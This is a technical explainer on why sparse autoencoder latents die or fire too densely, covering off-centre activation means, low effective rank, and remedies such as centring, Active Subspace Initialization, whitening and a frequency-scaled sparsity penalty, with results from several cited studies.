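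Take a latent with a negative shift of $-t$. It can only fire on an input whose signal exceeds $t$. Among $N$ inputs, the expected number of such signals is

$$N\left[1-\Phi\!\left(\frac{t\sqrt d}{\|\sigma\|}\right)\right],$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. Simon and colleagues treat the latent as dead when this number is below one, i.e. when $t$ exceeds $C$ standard deviations of the signal, with $C=\Phi^{-1}(1-1/N)$. For $N=100{,}000$, $C$ is 4.26. The share of latents whose shift is that negative is

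$$P(\text{never positive})=\Phi\!\left(-\frac{C}{\gamma}\right).$$

The number of dimensions cancels out, so the same $\gamma$ gives the same death rate in a narrow network and a wide one. The offset can come from one dimension or many, since only the length of $\mu$ matters.

A TopK SAE sets a higher bar, because a latent must also rank among the $k$ largest on at least one input. When $\gamma$ is large, the shifts almost completely determine the ranking, so the bar lies near the same value on every input. It is the value that only a share $k/n$ of the shifts exceed, or $t_k=\Phi^{-1}(1-k/n)$ standard deviations of the shifts. With $k=64$ and $n=8{,}192$, $t_k$ is 2.42. Replacing zero with this bar in the previous argument gives

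$$P(\text{never in the top }k)\approx\Phi\!\left(t_k-\frac{C}{\gamma}\right).$$

This rate already includes the latents that are never positive, so the two rates should not be added together. The formulas give the following values for 8,192 latents and $k=64$:

| $\gamma$ | Never positive | Never in the top 64 | Latents that ever fire | Their average frequency |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5 | 19.7% | 94.2% | about 480 | 13% |
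| 15 | 38.8% | 98.4% | about 130 | 48% |
| very large | 50% | 99.2% | 64 | 100% |

At $\gamma=15$, for example, $C/\gamma$ is 0.284, so the two rates are $\Phi(-0.284) \approx 0.39$ and $\Phi(2.136) \approx 0.98$. AlphaFold3 has a $\gamma$ of about 15, and about 98% of its latents were indeed dead at initialisation.

The ReLU rate can't exceed 50%, because a random direction is as likely to point towards the mean as away from it. The TopK rate approaches $1-k/n$, where the same 64 latents fire on every input and the rest never fire. With $\gamma$ fixed, widening the dictionary raises the TopK rate but leaves the ReLU rate unchanged. Anthropic's SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet were ReLU SAEs all trained on the same layer, so an off-centre mean cannot by itself explain why their dead share rose with width.

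### Always-on latents

The last two columns of the table follow from the fact that L0 is the sum of all activation frequencies. At $\gamma=15$, only about 130 latents ever fire and 64 are active on each input, so a live latent fires on 48% of inputs on average. Even at $\gamma=5$, the average live latent is above the 10% cut-off for a dense latent. The SAE therefore starts with far too many dead latents and, for the same reason, live latents that are far too dense.

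Without the TopK rule, at $\gamma=15$, about 39% of latents would be positive on every input and another 39% on none. The two shares are equal at other values of $\gamma$ too. Only the remaining 22% would respond to the content of the input. Always-on latents can learn to reconstruct the mean, but the bias $b$ could do this without using up any of L0.

In preliminary experiments for *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, SAEs with an L1 penalty showed the same symptom, with a small set of latents firing on every example and much of the dictionary unused. An off-centre mean would produce this pattern, but other causes might too. *Decompose Sparsely Where You Should, Absorb Densely Where You Should Not* gives some evidence that outlier dimensions contribute to dense latents in language models. It trains an SAE on Gemma 2 2B alongside a small dense component that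 absorbs outlier dimensions and the directions of greatest variance, which removes up to 84% of the dense latents. Because the component absorbs more than a constant offset, the result doesn't isolate the effect of the mean. Dense latents also need not all be artifacts, as *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) argues.

### Where the formulas hold

Simon and colleagues first tested the formulas on synthetic activations, where they could set $\gamma$ directly. The ReLU formula matched the observed rates closely, and the TopK formula became accurate above a $\gamma$ of about three. Below that, the signals noticeably affect the ranking. They also raise the threshold for entering the top $k$, because they widen the spread of pre-activations on any one input by a factor of about $\sqrt{1+1/\gamma^2}$. The increase is 2% at $\gamma=5$ but 12% at $\gamma=2$, so the TopK formula should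 underestimate the death rate when $\gamma$ is small. When Simon and colleagues kept the mean fixed and varied the standard deviations instead, the death rates followed the same curves, which supports using the ratio.

The length of the window matters much less here than it does for rare latents, because a latent with a strongly negative shift stays dead however long the window is. Lengthening the window from 100,000 to 10 million inputs raises $C$ from 4.26 to 5.20 and lowers the ReLU death rate from 19.7% to 14.9% at $\gamma=5$ and from 38.8% to 36.4% at $\gamma=15$.

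Simon and colleagues compared $\gamma$ with the share of latents dead at initialisation in 454 layers from 19 real networks. The rank correlation was 0.82 for latents that are never positive and 0.89 for latents that never reach the top $k$. This strongly supports the prediction, which has no fitted parameters. However, a rank correlation only measures whether layers with higher $\gamma$ have more dead latents, so the formula could still give the wrong percentages. Neighbouring layers of the same model are also unlikely to be independent tests.

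The formulas are least accurate where activations are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are more common than in a normal distribution. In layer 29 of ESM3, the largest of 100,000 signals was typically 8 standard deviations from zero, compared with 4.26 for a normal distribution. Such signals can activate latents that the formula counts as dead. At $\gamma=10$, replacing 4.26 with 8 would lower the predicted death rate for ReLU from 34% to 21%. In some layers of ESM3 and of ESM2, an earlier protein model, Simon and colleagues found 5–15% fewer permanently negative latents than predicted. In layers with nearly normal tails, the prediction was correct to within 1%.

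In layer 11 of GPT-2, 33% of latents were also dead at initialisation, meaning they never reached the top 64. The difference between GPT-2 and AlphaFold3 after training therefore depends on how many dead latents recover as well as how many start dead.

### Why some latents recover and others wait

A dead latent can revive only if other parameters change. Simon and colleagues studied this on synthetic activations with 50 dimensions and 100 known features, five of them active on each input. The SAE had 100 latents and $k=5$. They compared ordinary training, training with the bias $b$ frozen, and training with AuxK.

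At $\gamma=20$, latents that were positive but ranked too low revived within about 200,000 steps in all three conditions. They can revive without any change in the bias. Latents aligned with the mean fire on every input at first and soon learn to reconstruct the mean. Their decoder directions have a fixed length, so their activations must grow to do this. Once they fully reconstruct the mean, their activations shrink again, the activation needed to enter the top $k$ drops sharply, and other latents can reach it.

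Permanently negative latents depend entirely on the bias to revive. As $b$ approaches $\mu$, the input $x-b$ loses its constant offset and the negative shift disappears. During ordinary training at $\gamma=20$, the number of such latents fell slowly and had not reached zero after two million steps. When the bias was frozen, all of them stayed dead.

The falling bar also causes new deaths. As the aligned latents reduce their activations, some latents become permanently negative. At $\gamma=20$, these deaths offset half of the revival during the steepest part of the fall. At $\gamma=30$, the share of outranked latents fell by 32 percentage points while the share of permanently negative ones rose by 31. About a third of the dictionary had moved from one group to the other, so the total dead count hardly changed.

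The bias learns the mean more slowly as $\gamma$ rises. At a $\gamma$ of five or less, it reached about 99% of $\mu$ within 200,000 steps. At about 20, it reached 90% after two million steps, and at 30 or more only 50–70%, with 75–90% of latents still dead. Simon and colleagues give two reasons:

- A small change in an encoder weight has a large effect when the input is large, because the weight multiplies the input. A change in the bias has the same effect whatever the size of the input, so the bias must cover the whole distance to $\mu$ in small steps.
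- The latents learn to reconstruct the mean first, which removes most of the error that would otherwise move the bias. With all latents frozen, the bias reached 99% of $\mu$ in about 120,000 steps at $\gamma=20$. When the latents trained as well, it had reached only 87% after a million.

The distance can be very large in real networks. The mean activation of AlphaFold3, for example, has a length of about 80,000. Adam, the usual optimiser for SAEs, moves each parameter by roughly the learning rate per step. At a learning rate of 0.001, the highest that Simon and colleagues tried, 100,000 steps can move each coordinate of the bias by about 100. After 100,000 steps, the bias had covered less than 0.3% of the distance.

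$\gamma$ predicts how many latents start dead, but not how long they stay dead. Layer 9 of ESM3 and AlphaFold3 both have a $\gamma$ of about 15, and about 98% of latents start dead on each. But the mean on the ESM3 layer has a length of only about 500. After the same amount of training, 83% of latents were dead on the ESM3 layer and 98% on AlphaFold3. The AlphaFold3 figure is higher than the 72% in the opening comparison, so the final share there evidently depends on the training set-up too.

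Gao and colleagues noted that in theory the bias's learning rate should grow in proportion to the length of the input vectors, but that in practice their SAEs worked with an extremely wide range of values. This is consistent with the slow learning on AlphaFold3, because they scaled their inputs to length one and started the bias near the centre of the data, so it had little distance to cover.

### What AuxK repairs

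AuxK trains dead latents to reconstruct the remaining error, but the version that Simon and colleagues used can fail to revive some of them. It applies a ReLU before the auxiliary reconstruction, so a latent with a negative pre-activation contributes nothing to the reconstruction and gets no gradient from it. At every $\gamma$ they tested, the bias approached the mean at about the same rate with and without AuxK.

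AuxK helps by preventing new deaths. It gives outranked latents a gradient while the selection threshold is falling, which helps keep their pre-activations above zero. This prevented nearly all of the new deaths up to a $\gamma$ of about 20, but almost none at 30. At $\gamma=30$, most of the permanently negative latents had also been dead from the start, so preventing new deaths could not help them. The paper's introduction says AuxK accelerates the revival of outranked latents, but in the $\gamma=20$ experiment they revived on a similar timescale without it.

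On real networks, the benefit of AuxK ranges from large to negligible. In layer 24 of ESM3, where $\gamma$ is about 8, AuxK reduced the dead share at the end of training from about 75% to 25%. In the worst cases, the dead share stayed above 75%. The synthetic results at high $\gamma$ are less consistent. In one experiment at $\gamma=40$, AuxK removed nearly all dead latents after about 800,000 steps. In a comparison of learning rates at the same $\gamma$ but with a much larger dictionary, it left more than 84% of latents dead at all but the highest rate. AuxK may work at high $\gamma$ with enough training and a suitable learning rate, but not reliably.

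Ghost gradients don't repair this kind of death either. The factor $e^{\pi_i}$ in their gradient is only about 0.00005 at a pre-activation of $-10$. Simon and colleagues suspect this small factor is why the method fails here, but they did not test this.

### Starting the bias at the centre of the data

Since the bias takes so long to learn the mean, one remedy is to initialise it at the mean. With $b=\mu$, the pre-activation at initialisation becomes $e_i\cdot(x-\mu)$, which removes the shift. This mean-centring is equivalent to subtracting the mean from the data, and adds no computation once training has started. It reduced the share of dead latents at initialisation from 83% to nearly zero on ESM3, and from 98% to under 5% on AlphaFold3, in both cases without AuxK. In layer 24 of ESM3, the share stayed near zero throughout training. GPT-2 and other networks with a low $\gamma$ showed little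 change. This is good evidence that the mean causes the deaths, because centring changes nothing else about the SAE.

Simon and colleagues also tested whether the additional live latents capture anything useful. They took 187 biological concepts from the protein database Swiss-Prot and counted a concept as recovered if at least one latent predicted it with an F1 score above 0.7. The F1 score combines the share of a latent's detections that are correct with the share of true cases that it detects. The SAEs in this test used $k=16$:

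| Latents | Concepts recovered, uncentred | Concepts recovered, centred |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 2,048 | 61 | 100 |
| 4,096 | 69 | 121 |
| 8,192 | 73 | 127 |

The smallest centred SAE recovered more concepts than an uncentred one four times its size. Quadrupling the uncentred dictionary added only 12 concepts, as one would expect if most of the new latents are dead. The test covers only concepts that an earlier study recovered at least moderately well from ESM2. The score of 100 out of 187 therefore overstates how much of protein biology the SAE captures, but the comparison between the two columns is still fair.

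Simon and colleagues conclude that the live latents of a centred SAE are also of higher quality. The evidence for this is weaker, because an SAE can recover more concepts just by having more live latents. They also scored each latent by how similar its most strongly activating inputs are according to a separate model. On ESM3, about 5,000 latents in the centred SAE scored above zero, compared with about 1,500 in the uncentred one, but only about twice as many scored above 0.5. The centred SAE has more good latents, but its average live latent may be no better. Synthetic data gives more direct support, since the true features are known. At $\gamma=40$, the average cosine similarity between each true feature and its closest latent was 0.97 with centring and 0.38 without.

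A lower share of dead latents does not guarantee a better SAE. Normalising each token's vector reduced the share on ESM3 to about 20%, but the resulting SAE recovered fewer concepts than the uncentred baseline, where 75% of latents were dead. The normalisation shortens the mean, which may be why more latents revive, but it does not remove the offset.

The arithmetic mean is not always a safe centre, because in four of the 19 models a few tokens with extremely long vectors pull it away from the typical token. In layer 16 of ModernBERT, a text encoder, 55% of latents were dead at initialisation without centring, 89% with the arithmetic mean as the starting bias, and none with the geometric median. The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the activation vectors. It is much less sensitive to extreme values than the mean, which minimises the total squared distance.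 Simon and colleagues recommend the geometric median as the default and estimate it from only 500 tokens.

Gao and colleagues already started the bias at the geometric median in OpenAI's recipe, and *Breaking the Block* (2025), which trains SAEs on chat models, does the same. The uncentred baseline is thus close to OpenAI's recipe without this step, and its 72% dead latents on AlphaFold3 shouldn't count against the full recipe. According to Simon and colleagues, however, OpenAI published no ablation of the step, and Anthropic dropped it from its later SAEs, so it was easy to regard as optional. The encoders in *Gemma Scope* (2024), a collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, subtract no bias from their input. Starting each latent's encoder bias at $-e_i\cdot\mu$ can still centre an SAE of this type, because it cancels the shift. The encoder biases in Anthropic's 2025 recipe have a similar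 effect.

### Deaths that centring does not prevent

Most of the evidence concerns TopK SAEs on the main activation vector between layers. Centring also helped JumpReLU SAEs, and on DINOv2-L, a vision model, it reduced the share of dead latents from 63% to zero. It also reduced the share to zero on AlphaFold3, but L0 was above 640 instead of the intended 64. Dead latents are easy to avoid when ten times as many latents fire on each input, so the share of dead latents means little without the L0.

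Latents can also die during training in an SAE that starts with none dead. Simon and colleagues trained centred ReLU SAEs on Stable Diffusion 3.5, an image generator, with several strengths of the L1 penalty. At the highest, about 80% of latents died. They also warn that a high learning rate can kill latents with or without centring, but their evidence is contradictory, because the comparison they cite shows fewer than 6% dead latents in centred SAEs at every learning rate. The Adam optimiser may be another cause. When a latent has been silent for a long time, Adam's running averages for it are out of date, and its next firing can trigger an update large enough to silence it again. Centring does not prevent this, and Simon and colleagues did not test remedies.

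*On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* claims that subtracting the mean eliminates the deaths that the mean causes. The conference's lay summary claims that it eliminates death in every model tested, but the paper reports one clear exception among its representative layers. On Evo1, a model of DNA sequences, 73% of latents were still dead at initialisation after centring, because nearly all of the variation in its activations lies in a few directions.

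## Attention outputs and Evo1: death caused by too few active directions

On Evo1, the DNA model where centring failed, four of the 4,096 principal components account for 99% of the variance. Principal components are perpendicular directions, ordered by how much the activations vary along them. Latents that point in other directions barely respond to differences between inputs, so they rarely reach the top $k$ even when the mean is zero. The variance of attention outputs in language models is also concentrated in relatively few directions, though less strongly, and SAEs trained on these outputs also have many dead latents.

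### A two-dimensional example

Suppose the activations have two independent, normally distributed coordinates with mean zero and standard deviations of 100 and 1. A TopK SAE with $k=1$ and zero biases has four latents:

| Latent | Encoder direction | Standard deviation of pre-activation | Share of inputs on which it fires |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| A | (1, 0) | 100 | 49.5% |
| B | (0.8, 0.6) | 80 | 0.4% |
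| C | (−1, 0) | 100 | 49.8% |
| D | (0, 1) | 1 | 0.2% |

On the input (100, 1), the pre-activations of A, B and D are 100, 80.6 and 1. D can only have the largest pre-activation when the first coordinate is close to zero. B's pre-activation varies almost as much as A's, but it peaks on the same inputs and is nearly always the second largest. If both coordinates had the same standard deviation, B would fire on 12.5% of inputs and D on 20%.

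In general, the variance of a latent's pre-activation is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\pi_i)=\sum_{j=1}^{d}\lambda_j\,(e_i\cdot u_j)^2,$$

where $u_j$ is the $j$-th principal component and $\lambda_j$ the variance along it. In the extreme case where activations vary along only one direction, the ranking depends only on each latent's weight on that direction. The $k$ latents with the most positive weights win on one side of the mean, and the $k$ with the most negative weights win on the other. At most $2k$ latents ever fire, which is 128 out of 8,192 for $k=64$, and widening the dictionary would not add any.

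### The effective rank of attention outputs

Transformers alternate between attention layers, which move information between tokens, and MLP layers, which process each token separately. Both add their outputs to the residual stream, the main activation vector that runs through the network. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, measured how many directions each of these activations uses. They collected 10 million vectors of each type, subtracted the mean and computed the singular values $s_j$, which are proportional to the standard deviations along the principal components. The effective rank is

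$$\exp\Big(-\sum_j p_j\ln p_j\Big),\qquad p_j=\frac{s_j}{\sum_l s_l}.$$

If $r$ directions vary equally and the others don't vary at all, the effective rank is $r$.

Attention outputs typically had an effective rank of about 60% of the dimension, compared with about 90% for MLP outputs and the residual stream. In layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B, their effective rank was about 2,520 out of 4,096. Keeping the top 39% of components of this layer's attention output recovered 99% of the language model's loss, while MLP outputs and the residual stream needed at least 95% of their components. Wang and colleagues attribute the low rank largely to the matrix that combines the outputs of the attention heads, which shrinks some directions much more than others.

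Their appendix contains exceptions to the pattern they call universal. In the middle layer of Qwen3-4B, an open model from Alibaba, the residual stream has a lower effective rank than the attention output (990 versus 1,122). The same is true of Qwen3-8B on computer code.

### How rank relates to dead latents

Wang and colleagues first looked at Llama Scope, a published collection of SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B, and found more dead latents where the effective rank was lower. They then trained their own TopK SAEs at several levels of sparsity. With 32,768 latents and a window of 10 million tokens, the dead shares were:

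| Activation | Effective rank | $k=32$ | $k=64$ | $k=128$ |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Layer 7, attention output | 2,351 | 90% | 76% | 57% |
| Layer 7, residual stream | 3,664 | 7% | 0.1% | 0% |
| Layer 15, attention output | 2,506 | 80% | 55% | 26% |
| Layer 15, residual stream | 3,611 | 46% | 8% | 0.1% |
| Layer 23, attention output | 2,654 | 70% | 57% | 39% |
| Layer 23, residual stream | 3,634 | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

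Attention outputs had more dead latents than the residual stream in every comparison. But effective rank doesn't reliably predict the exact share of latents that die. The residual streams of layers 15 and 23 have almost the same effective rank, yet at $k=32$, 46% of latents were dead on layer 15 and 0.3% on layer 23. The dead share also depends strongly on L0. Quadrupling $k$ cut it from 80% to 26% on the attention output of layer 15.

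The paper's abstract calls low rank a key factor in dead latents, while its discussion concedes that the causal mechanism is unresolved. The unequal competition of the two-dimensional example probably isn't the main cause here. If $r$ out of $d$ directions vary equally and the rest don't vary, the variance that random latents pick up differs between them by a relative standard deviation of about

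$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{r}\Big(1-\frac{r}{d}\Big)}.$$

For $d=4{,}096$, this is 71% with four active directions but only 4% with 1,000. Random latents on attention outputs should therefore start out nearly alike, apart from any effect of the mean. An off-centre mean may have caused some of the deaths, because Wang and colleagues initialised both of the SAE's biases to zero.

The other deaths presumably happen during training. A random starting direction lies mostly in directions where the activations hardly vary. When a latent fires, its gradient turns it towards the inputs, and so towards the active directions. Its pre-activations then grow relative to those of latents that have not yet turned. This is only a plausible account, but it would explain why a better starting direction helps.

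### Active Subspace Initialization

Wang and colleagues propose to start all latents in the active directions, a method they call Active Subspace Initialization (ASI). It takes the top $d_{\text{init}}$ principal components as the columns of a matrix $V$, draws random decoder directions and projects them onto these components:

$$v_i\leftarrow VV^{\top}v_i,\qquad e_i\leftarrow v_i .$$

Training then proceeds as usual, and the latents can leave the subspace. The default is $d_{\text{init}}=768$ for activations with 4,096 dimensions, but anything from 256 to 2,048 worked acceptably. The choice of directions matters, because projecting onto a random subspace instead made the SAEs worse on every measure.

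The following results are for attention outputs, with 32,768 latents and $k=50$. "Error" is the normalised mean squared error:

| Model and layer | Dead, TopK | Dead, AuxK | Dead, ASI | Error, TopK | Error, AuxK | Error, ASI |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 7 | 25,836 | 98 | 5,308 | 0.329 | 0.298 | 0.289 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 15 | 16,144 | 55 | 4 | 0.334 | 0.322 | 0.317 |
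| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 23 | 15,542 | 332 | 27 | 0.213 | 0.202 | 0.201 |
| Qwen3-8B, layer 8 | 19,048 | 4 | 7 | 0.312 | 0.288 | 0.285 |
| Qwen3-8B, layer 26 | 16,286 | 66 | 566 | 0.301 | 0.281 | 0.281 |

ASI had the lowest error in every row, although its lead over AuxK was small. On layer 7 of Llama, it left 16% of latents dead but still reconstructed better than AuxK, which left 0.3% dead, so choosing between them by dead count alone would have been a mistake. The additional live latents also seem to be of normal quality. In a blind rating, from one to five, of how consistent each latent's activating examples were, latents from the ASI and ordinary SAEs averaged 3.54 and 3.52, but the rating covered only 50 latents from each.

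Wang and colleagues needed both ASI and SparseAdam to achieve the headline result in their abstract, a fall from 87% to under 1% dead latents in an SAE with one million latents. At that size, ASI alone left more latents dead than AuxK did, though again with lower error. SparseAdam, which replaced Adam, updates a latent's weights and running averages only when the latent has a non-zero gradient. This avoids the overly large updates that Adam can make when a latent fires after a long inactive period.

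ASI makes little difference when L0 starts high and falls during training, as in Anthropic's 2025 recipe. While many latents fire at once, their directions drift out of the active subspace, and the benefit is gone by the time L0 is low. Wang and colleagues suggest training on only the top principal components until L0 reaches its target, then continuing in the full space.

### Evo1

Evo1 is a much more extreme case, in which some latents consistently outrank others from the start. In layer 14, Simon and colleagues found that 96% of latents were dead at initialisation. 17% were never positive, and the other 79% were sometimes positive but never reached the top 64. Centring left no latent permanently negative, but 73% still never reached the top 64. After training, about 58% were dead.

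The live latents had a median pre-activation variance 2.9 times that of the dead ones, but variance did not fully determine which latents died. Some latents with moderate variance died because, like latent B in the example, they tracked the same few signals as stronger latents and never outranked them.

To test the cause, Simon and colleagues gradually equalised the variances by replacing each $\lambda_j$ with $\lambda_j^{1-\alpha}$. The share of latents dead at initialisation fell steadily as $\alpha$ rose and reached zero at about $\alpha = 0.6$, where a thousandfold difference in variance shrinks to a factor of about 16. This is strong evidence that the concentration of variance causes the deaths, since the change leaves the principal components the same.

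Rescaling each original coordinate to unit variance lowered the share only to 49%. The coordinates remain correlated, so a few directions that combine many coordinates can still dominate.

ASI doesn't help much on Evo1 either. A 768-dimensional subspace contains the few dominant components, and these still determine the ranking. The share of dead latents is low only at $d_{\text{init}}=1$ or 2, where all latents start on one line or in one plane, and a large dictionary is of little use when its latents start out that similar.

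### Whitening changes what counts as an error

Setting $\alpha=1$ gives PCA whitening, which rescales the centred activations to unit variance along every principal component:

$$y_j=\frac{u_j\cdot(x-\mu)}{\sqrt{\lambda_j}} .$$

In practice one adds a small constant to $\lambda_j$ to avoid over-amplifying directions with almost no variance. After whitening, Simon and colleagues found no dead latents at initialisation on any network they tested, including Evo1.

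ASI changes only where training starts. Whitening changes the data, and with it the goal of training if the SAE's loss is computed on $y$:

$$\|y-\hat y\|^2=\sum_{j=1}^{d}\frac{\big(u_j\cdot(x-\hat x)\big)^2}{\lambda_j}.$$

After whitening, an error in a direction with a thousandth of the variance counts a thousand times as much. In the two-dimensional example, an SAE that reconstructs the first coordinate perfectly and ignores the second explains 99.99% of the variance before whitening and 50% after. On Evo1, the 4,092 weakest components hold 1% of the original variance but 99.9% of the whitened variance. If they contain mostly noise, the SAE will use most of its latents to reconstruct noise.

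Results on language models suggest that the weaker directions often contain something useful. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) studied models in which a few extremely large activations put most of the variance into the first principal component. A standard SAE on Qwen-2.5-7B left only 0.04% of the total variance unexplained, but 32% of the variance outside that component. Whitening reduced the error outside the component by 39% but made the total error 2.4 times as large. Despite the higher total error, the language model's predictions with the SAE inserted improved. On GPT-2, however, whitening reduced the outside error by less than 2% and made the predictions slightly worse.

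Delisle and Tan prefer to remove only the dominant component before training and add it back to the reconstruction. On Qwen-2.5-7B, this lowered the outside error by almost as much as whitening did, and also lowered the total error. Removing four components from Evo1 in the same way might be a good compromise, but neither paper tests it.

Some evidence suggests that whitening also improves the latents themselves. *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning* (Sarawatula and Klindt, 2025) compared SAEs trained with and without whitening on Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B. For TopK SAEs, the accuracy of sparse probing with one latent rose from 0.754 to 0.809, while explained variance fell from 0.837 to 0.794. Two tests of how well latents separate different concepts improved significantly for ReLU SAEs but not for TopK.

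Simon and colleagues attribute these gains to the reweighted loss. But Sarawatula and Klindt write that they undo the whitening before computing the reconstruction loss, which would leave the original weighting of directions unchanged. They also say reconstruction got worse because whitening gives all directions equal importance, which seems to conflict with that description, so it is unclear why their latents improved.

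### The 2% rule

Simon and colleagues propose checking whether the effective rank of the activations is below about 2% of the dimension. If it is, they say centring is not enough and recommend whitening, or ASI with a very small $d_{\text{init}}$ if one wants to keep the original loss. The check requires only one batch of activations, each rescaled to the same length.

Simon and colleagues compute effective rank from the variances $\lambda_j$ instead of the singular values, which gives much lower numbers. For example, if 100 of 1,000 dimensions have a standard deviation of 10 and the rest have a standard deviation of one, the effective rank is 57% of the number of dimensions when computed from singular values and 16% when computed from variances. The 60% that Wang and colleagues report for attention outputs therefore can't be compared with the 2% threshold. Simon and colleagues overlook this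 when they compare their ranks of 3 to 31 with Wang and colleagues' 1,000 to 2,400, although Evo1 is clearly the more extreme case by either measure.

The rule comes from the worst layer of each of 19 networks. In the 11 layers with an effective rank above 2%, centring left at most 1% of latents dead at initialisation. Of the eight layers below 2%, five had between 21% and 73% of latents dead after centring, but the other three had less than 3%. So a low effective rank is a reason to count the dead latents after centring, and only a high count justifies whitening. The rule covers only latents that are dead before training begins, so an effective rank above 2% does not guarantee that latents will stay alive during training.

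## Google DeepMind's attempt to remove frequently firing latents

The remedies so far deal with latents that never fire. Researchers at Google DeepMind instead tried to train SAEs without dense latents, which fire frequently.

Dense latents looked like faults for two reasons. Researchers usually interpret a latent by reading the passages on which it fires, and for many dense latents these passages have nothing obvious in common. Dense latents also use up a lot of L0, which is wasted if they represent nothing in particular.

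### Dense latents by SAE type

In June 2024, Cunningham and Conerly at Anthropic compared TopK and Gated SAEs with standard SAEs, which use an L1 penalty. They counted the latents above two frequencies:

| SAE | L0 | Latents above 1% | Latents above 0.1% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| TopK, $k=50$ | 50 | 261 | 8,076 |
| TopK, $k=20$ | 20 | 54 | 2,855 |
| Gated | 37 | 8 | 4,998 |
| Standard | 38 | 13 | 360 |

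The TopK SAE with $k=20$ had four times as many latents with firing frequencies above 1% as the standard SAE did, although its L0 was about half as high. Cunningham and Conerly write that TopK and Gated SAEs both have more dense latents than standard SAEs, but the Gated SAE had more only at the 0.1% cut-off.

They considered the densest latents a problem at higher L0. With $k=100$, dozens of latents fired on more than 10% of tokens and seemed largely uninterpretable. Some runs with high $k$ had several that fired on 20–50% of tokens for no clear reason. In an SAE with $k=20$ and about 256,000 latents, the densest latents did not seem pathological to them. They advised aiming for a lower L0.

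Rajamanoharan and colleagues found a similar pattern on Gemma 2 9B. At an L0 of about 70, the firing-frequency histograms of their JumpReLU and TopK SAEs had a small separate peak at high frequencies. The Gated SAEs had no such peak but had an excess of latents that fired on 1% to 10% of tokens. Dense JumpReLU latents tended to be less interpretable than others, though they became more interpretable as L0 fell.

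Cunningham and Conerly regard dense latents as a common result of methods that reduce shrinkage. The Gated SAEs' lack of a peak would fit this view if their L1 penalty, which grows with activation strength, prevents one. In a comment on *JumpReLU SAEs Early Access to Gemma 2 SAEs*, one of the developers guessed that an L1 penalty would remove the dense latents from JumpReLU SAEs too, but had not checked.

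### Why the L0 penalty does not prevent dense latents

L0 is the sum of all latents' activation frequencies, so the JumpReLU penalty $\lambda L_0$ depends only on the mean of those frequencies, not their spread. One latent that fires on 10% of tokens adds as much to the penalty as 100 latents that each fire on 0.1%.

The gradient that trains the thresholds leads to the same conclusion. Let $\rho_i$ be the density of a latent's pre-activations at its threshold $\theta_i$, and $g_i$ the average increase in reconstruction error from removing a firing right at the threshold. Rajamanoharan and colleagues derive

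$$\frac{\partial\,\mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}]}{\partial\theta_i}=(g_i-\lambda)\,\rho_i .$$

Training lowers the threshold as long as $g_i$ exceeds $\lambda$, regardless of how often the latent fires. If firing improves the reconstruction by slightly more than $\lambda$ on half of all tokens, the latent will fire on half of all tokens.

TopK also allows latents to fire frequently, because it limits how many latents fire on each input but not how often any one latent fires across inputs. Rajamanoharan and colleagues saw no obvious way to reduce dense latents in TopK SAEs. They expected that changing the loss could reduce them in JumpReLU SAEs, because the same gradient estimation method works for other penalties that depend on which latents fire.

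### A penalty that grows with frequency

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried such a loss. They kept the L0 penalty and added a term proportional to the mean squared frequency. With $\tau$ for a frequency scale that the user chooses, one can write the new penalty as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{sparsity}}=\lambda\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(p_i+\frac{p_i^2}{\tau}\right).$$

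Training estimates each $p_i$ from the current batch. For a latent far below $\tau$, the first term dominates and the penalty is almost the usual one. For a latent far above $\tau$, the second term dominates. In the threshold gradient, $\lambda$ becomes

$$\lambda\left(1+\frac{2p_i}{\tau}\right),$$

so an additional firing costs more the more often the latent already fires. With $\tau=10\%$, for example, it costs $1.02\lambda$ for a latent that fires on 0.1% of tokens, $3\lambda$ for one that fires on 10%, and $11\lambda$ for one that fires on 50%.

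Penalising only the squared frequencies would be simpler and would not require $\tau$. Smith and colleagues advise against it because

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}p_i^2=n\left(\bar p^{\,2}+\mathrm{Var}(p)\right).$$

Here $\bar p$ is the mean frequency. If it stays fixed, minimising this penalty minimises the variance of the latents' frequencies, which pushes all latents towards the same frequency. Firings of rare latents would be penalised very little, so the SAE would lose its rare latents as well as its dense ones. It would then be a poor match for features that differ greatly in how common they are.

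### Results on Gemma 2 9B

Smith and colleagues trained SAEs with about 131,000 latents on layer 20 of instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B. They tried two values of $\tau$ and compared the results with standard JumpReLU, Gated and TopK SAEs.

The penalty largely eliminated the dense latents, and the rest of the frequency histogram kept its shape, especially with one of the two values of $\tau$. Reconstruction was slightly worse than for standard JumpReLU SAEs at the same L0, but still compared favourably with TopK and Gated SAEs. Rajamanoharan and colleagues had warned that suppressing dense latents might reduce JumpReLU SAEs to the level of Gated ones, but it did not.

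To score interpretability, Smith and colleagues had a language model write an explanation of each latent from examples and then predict the latent's activations on other texts. The score $s_i$ is the rank correlation between predicted and actual activations. Most studies average this score over latents, which gives a latent that fires on half of all tokens no more weight than one that fires once in a million. Smith and colleagues also weighted each latent by its frequency:

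$$\bar s_{\text{freq}}=\frac{\sum_i p_i s_i}{\sum_i p_i}=\frac{1}{L_0}\sum_i p_i s_i .$$

Suppose an SAE with 131,000 latents and an L0 of 100 has 60 latents that each fire on half of all tokens. These account for 30 of the 100 latents active on an average token. If their scores are zero, they lower the frequency-weighted average by 30%, but the ordinary average by less than 0.05%. The weighted average is the better measure for someone who wants to understand the latents active on a given text.

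The ordinary averages showed no clear pattern, though Gated and TopK SAEs scored slightly better. The frequency-weighted averages fell as L0 rose for nearly all SAEs, but with the new penalty they rose again at high L0. SAEs with the new penalty tended to score better than standard JumpReLU SAEs on the weighted measure, although Gated SAEs seemed to be best at low L0.

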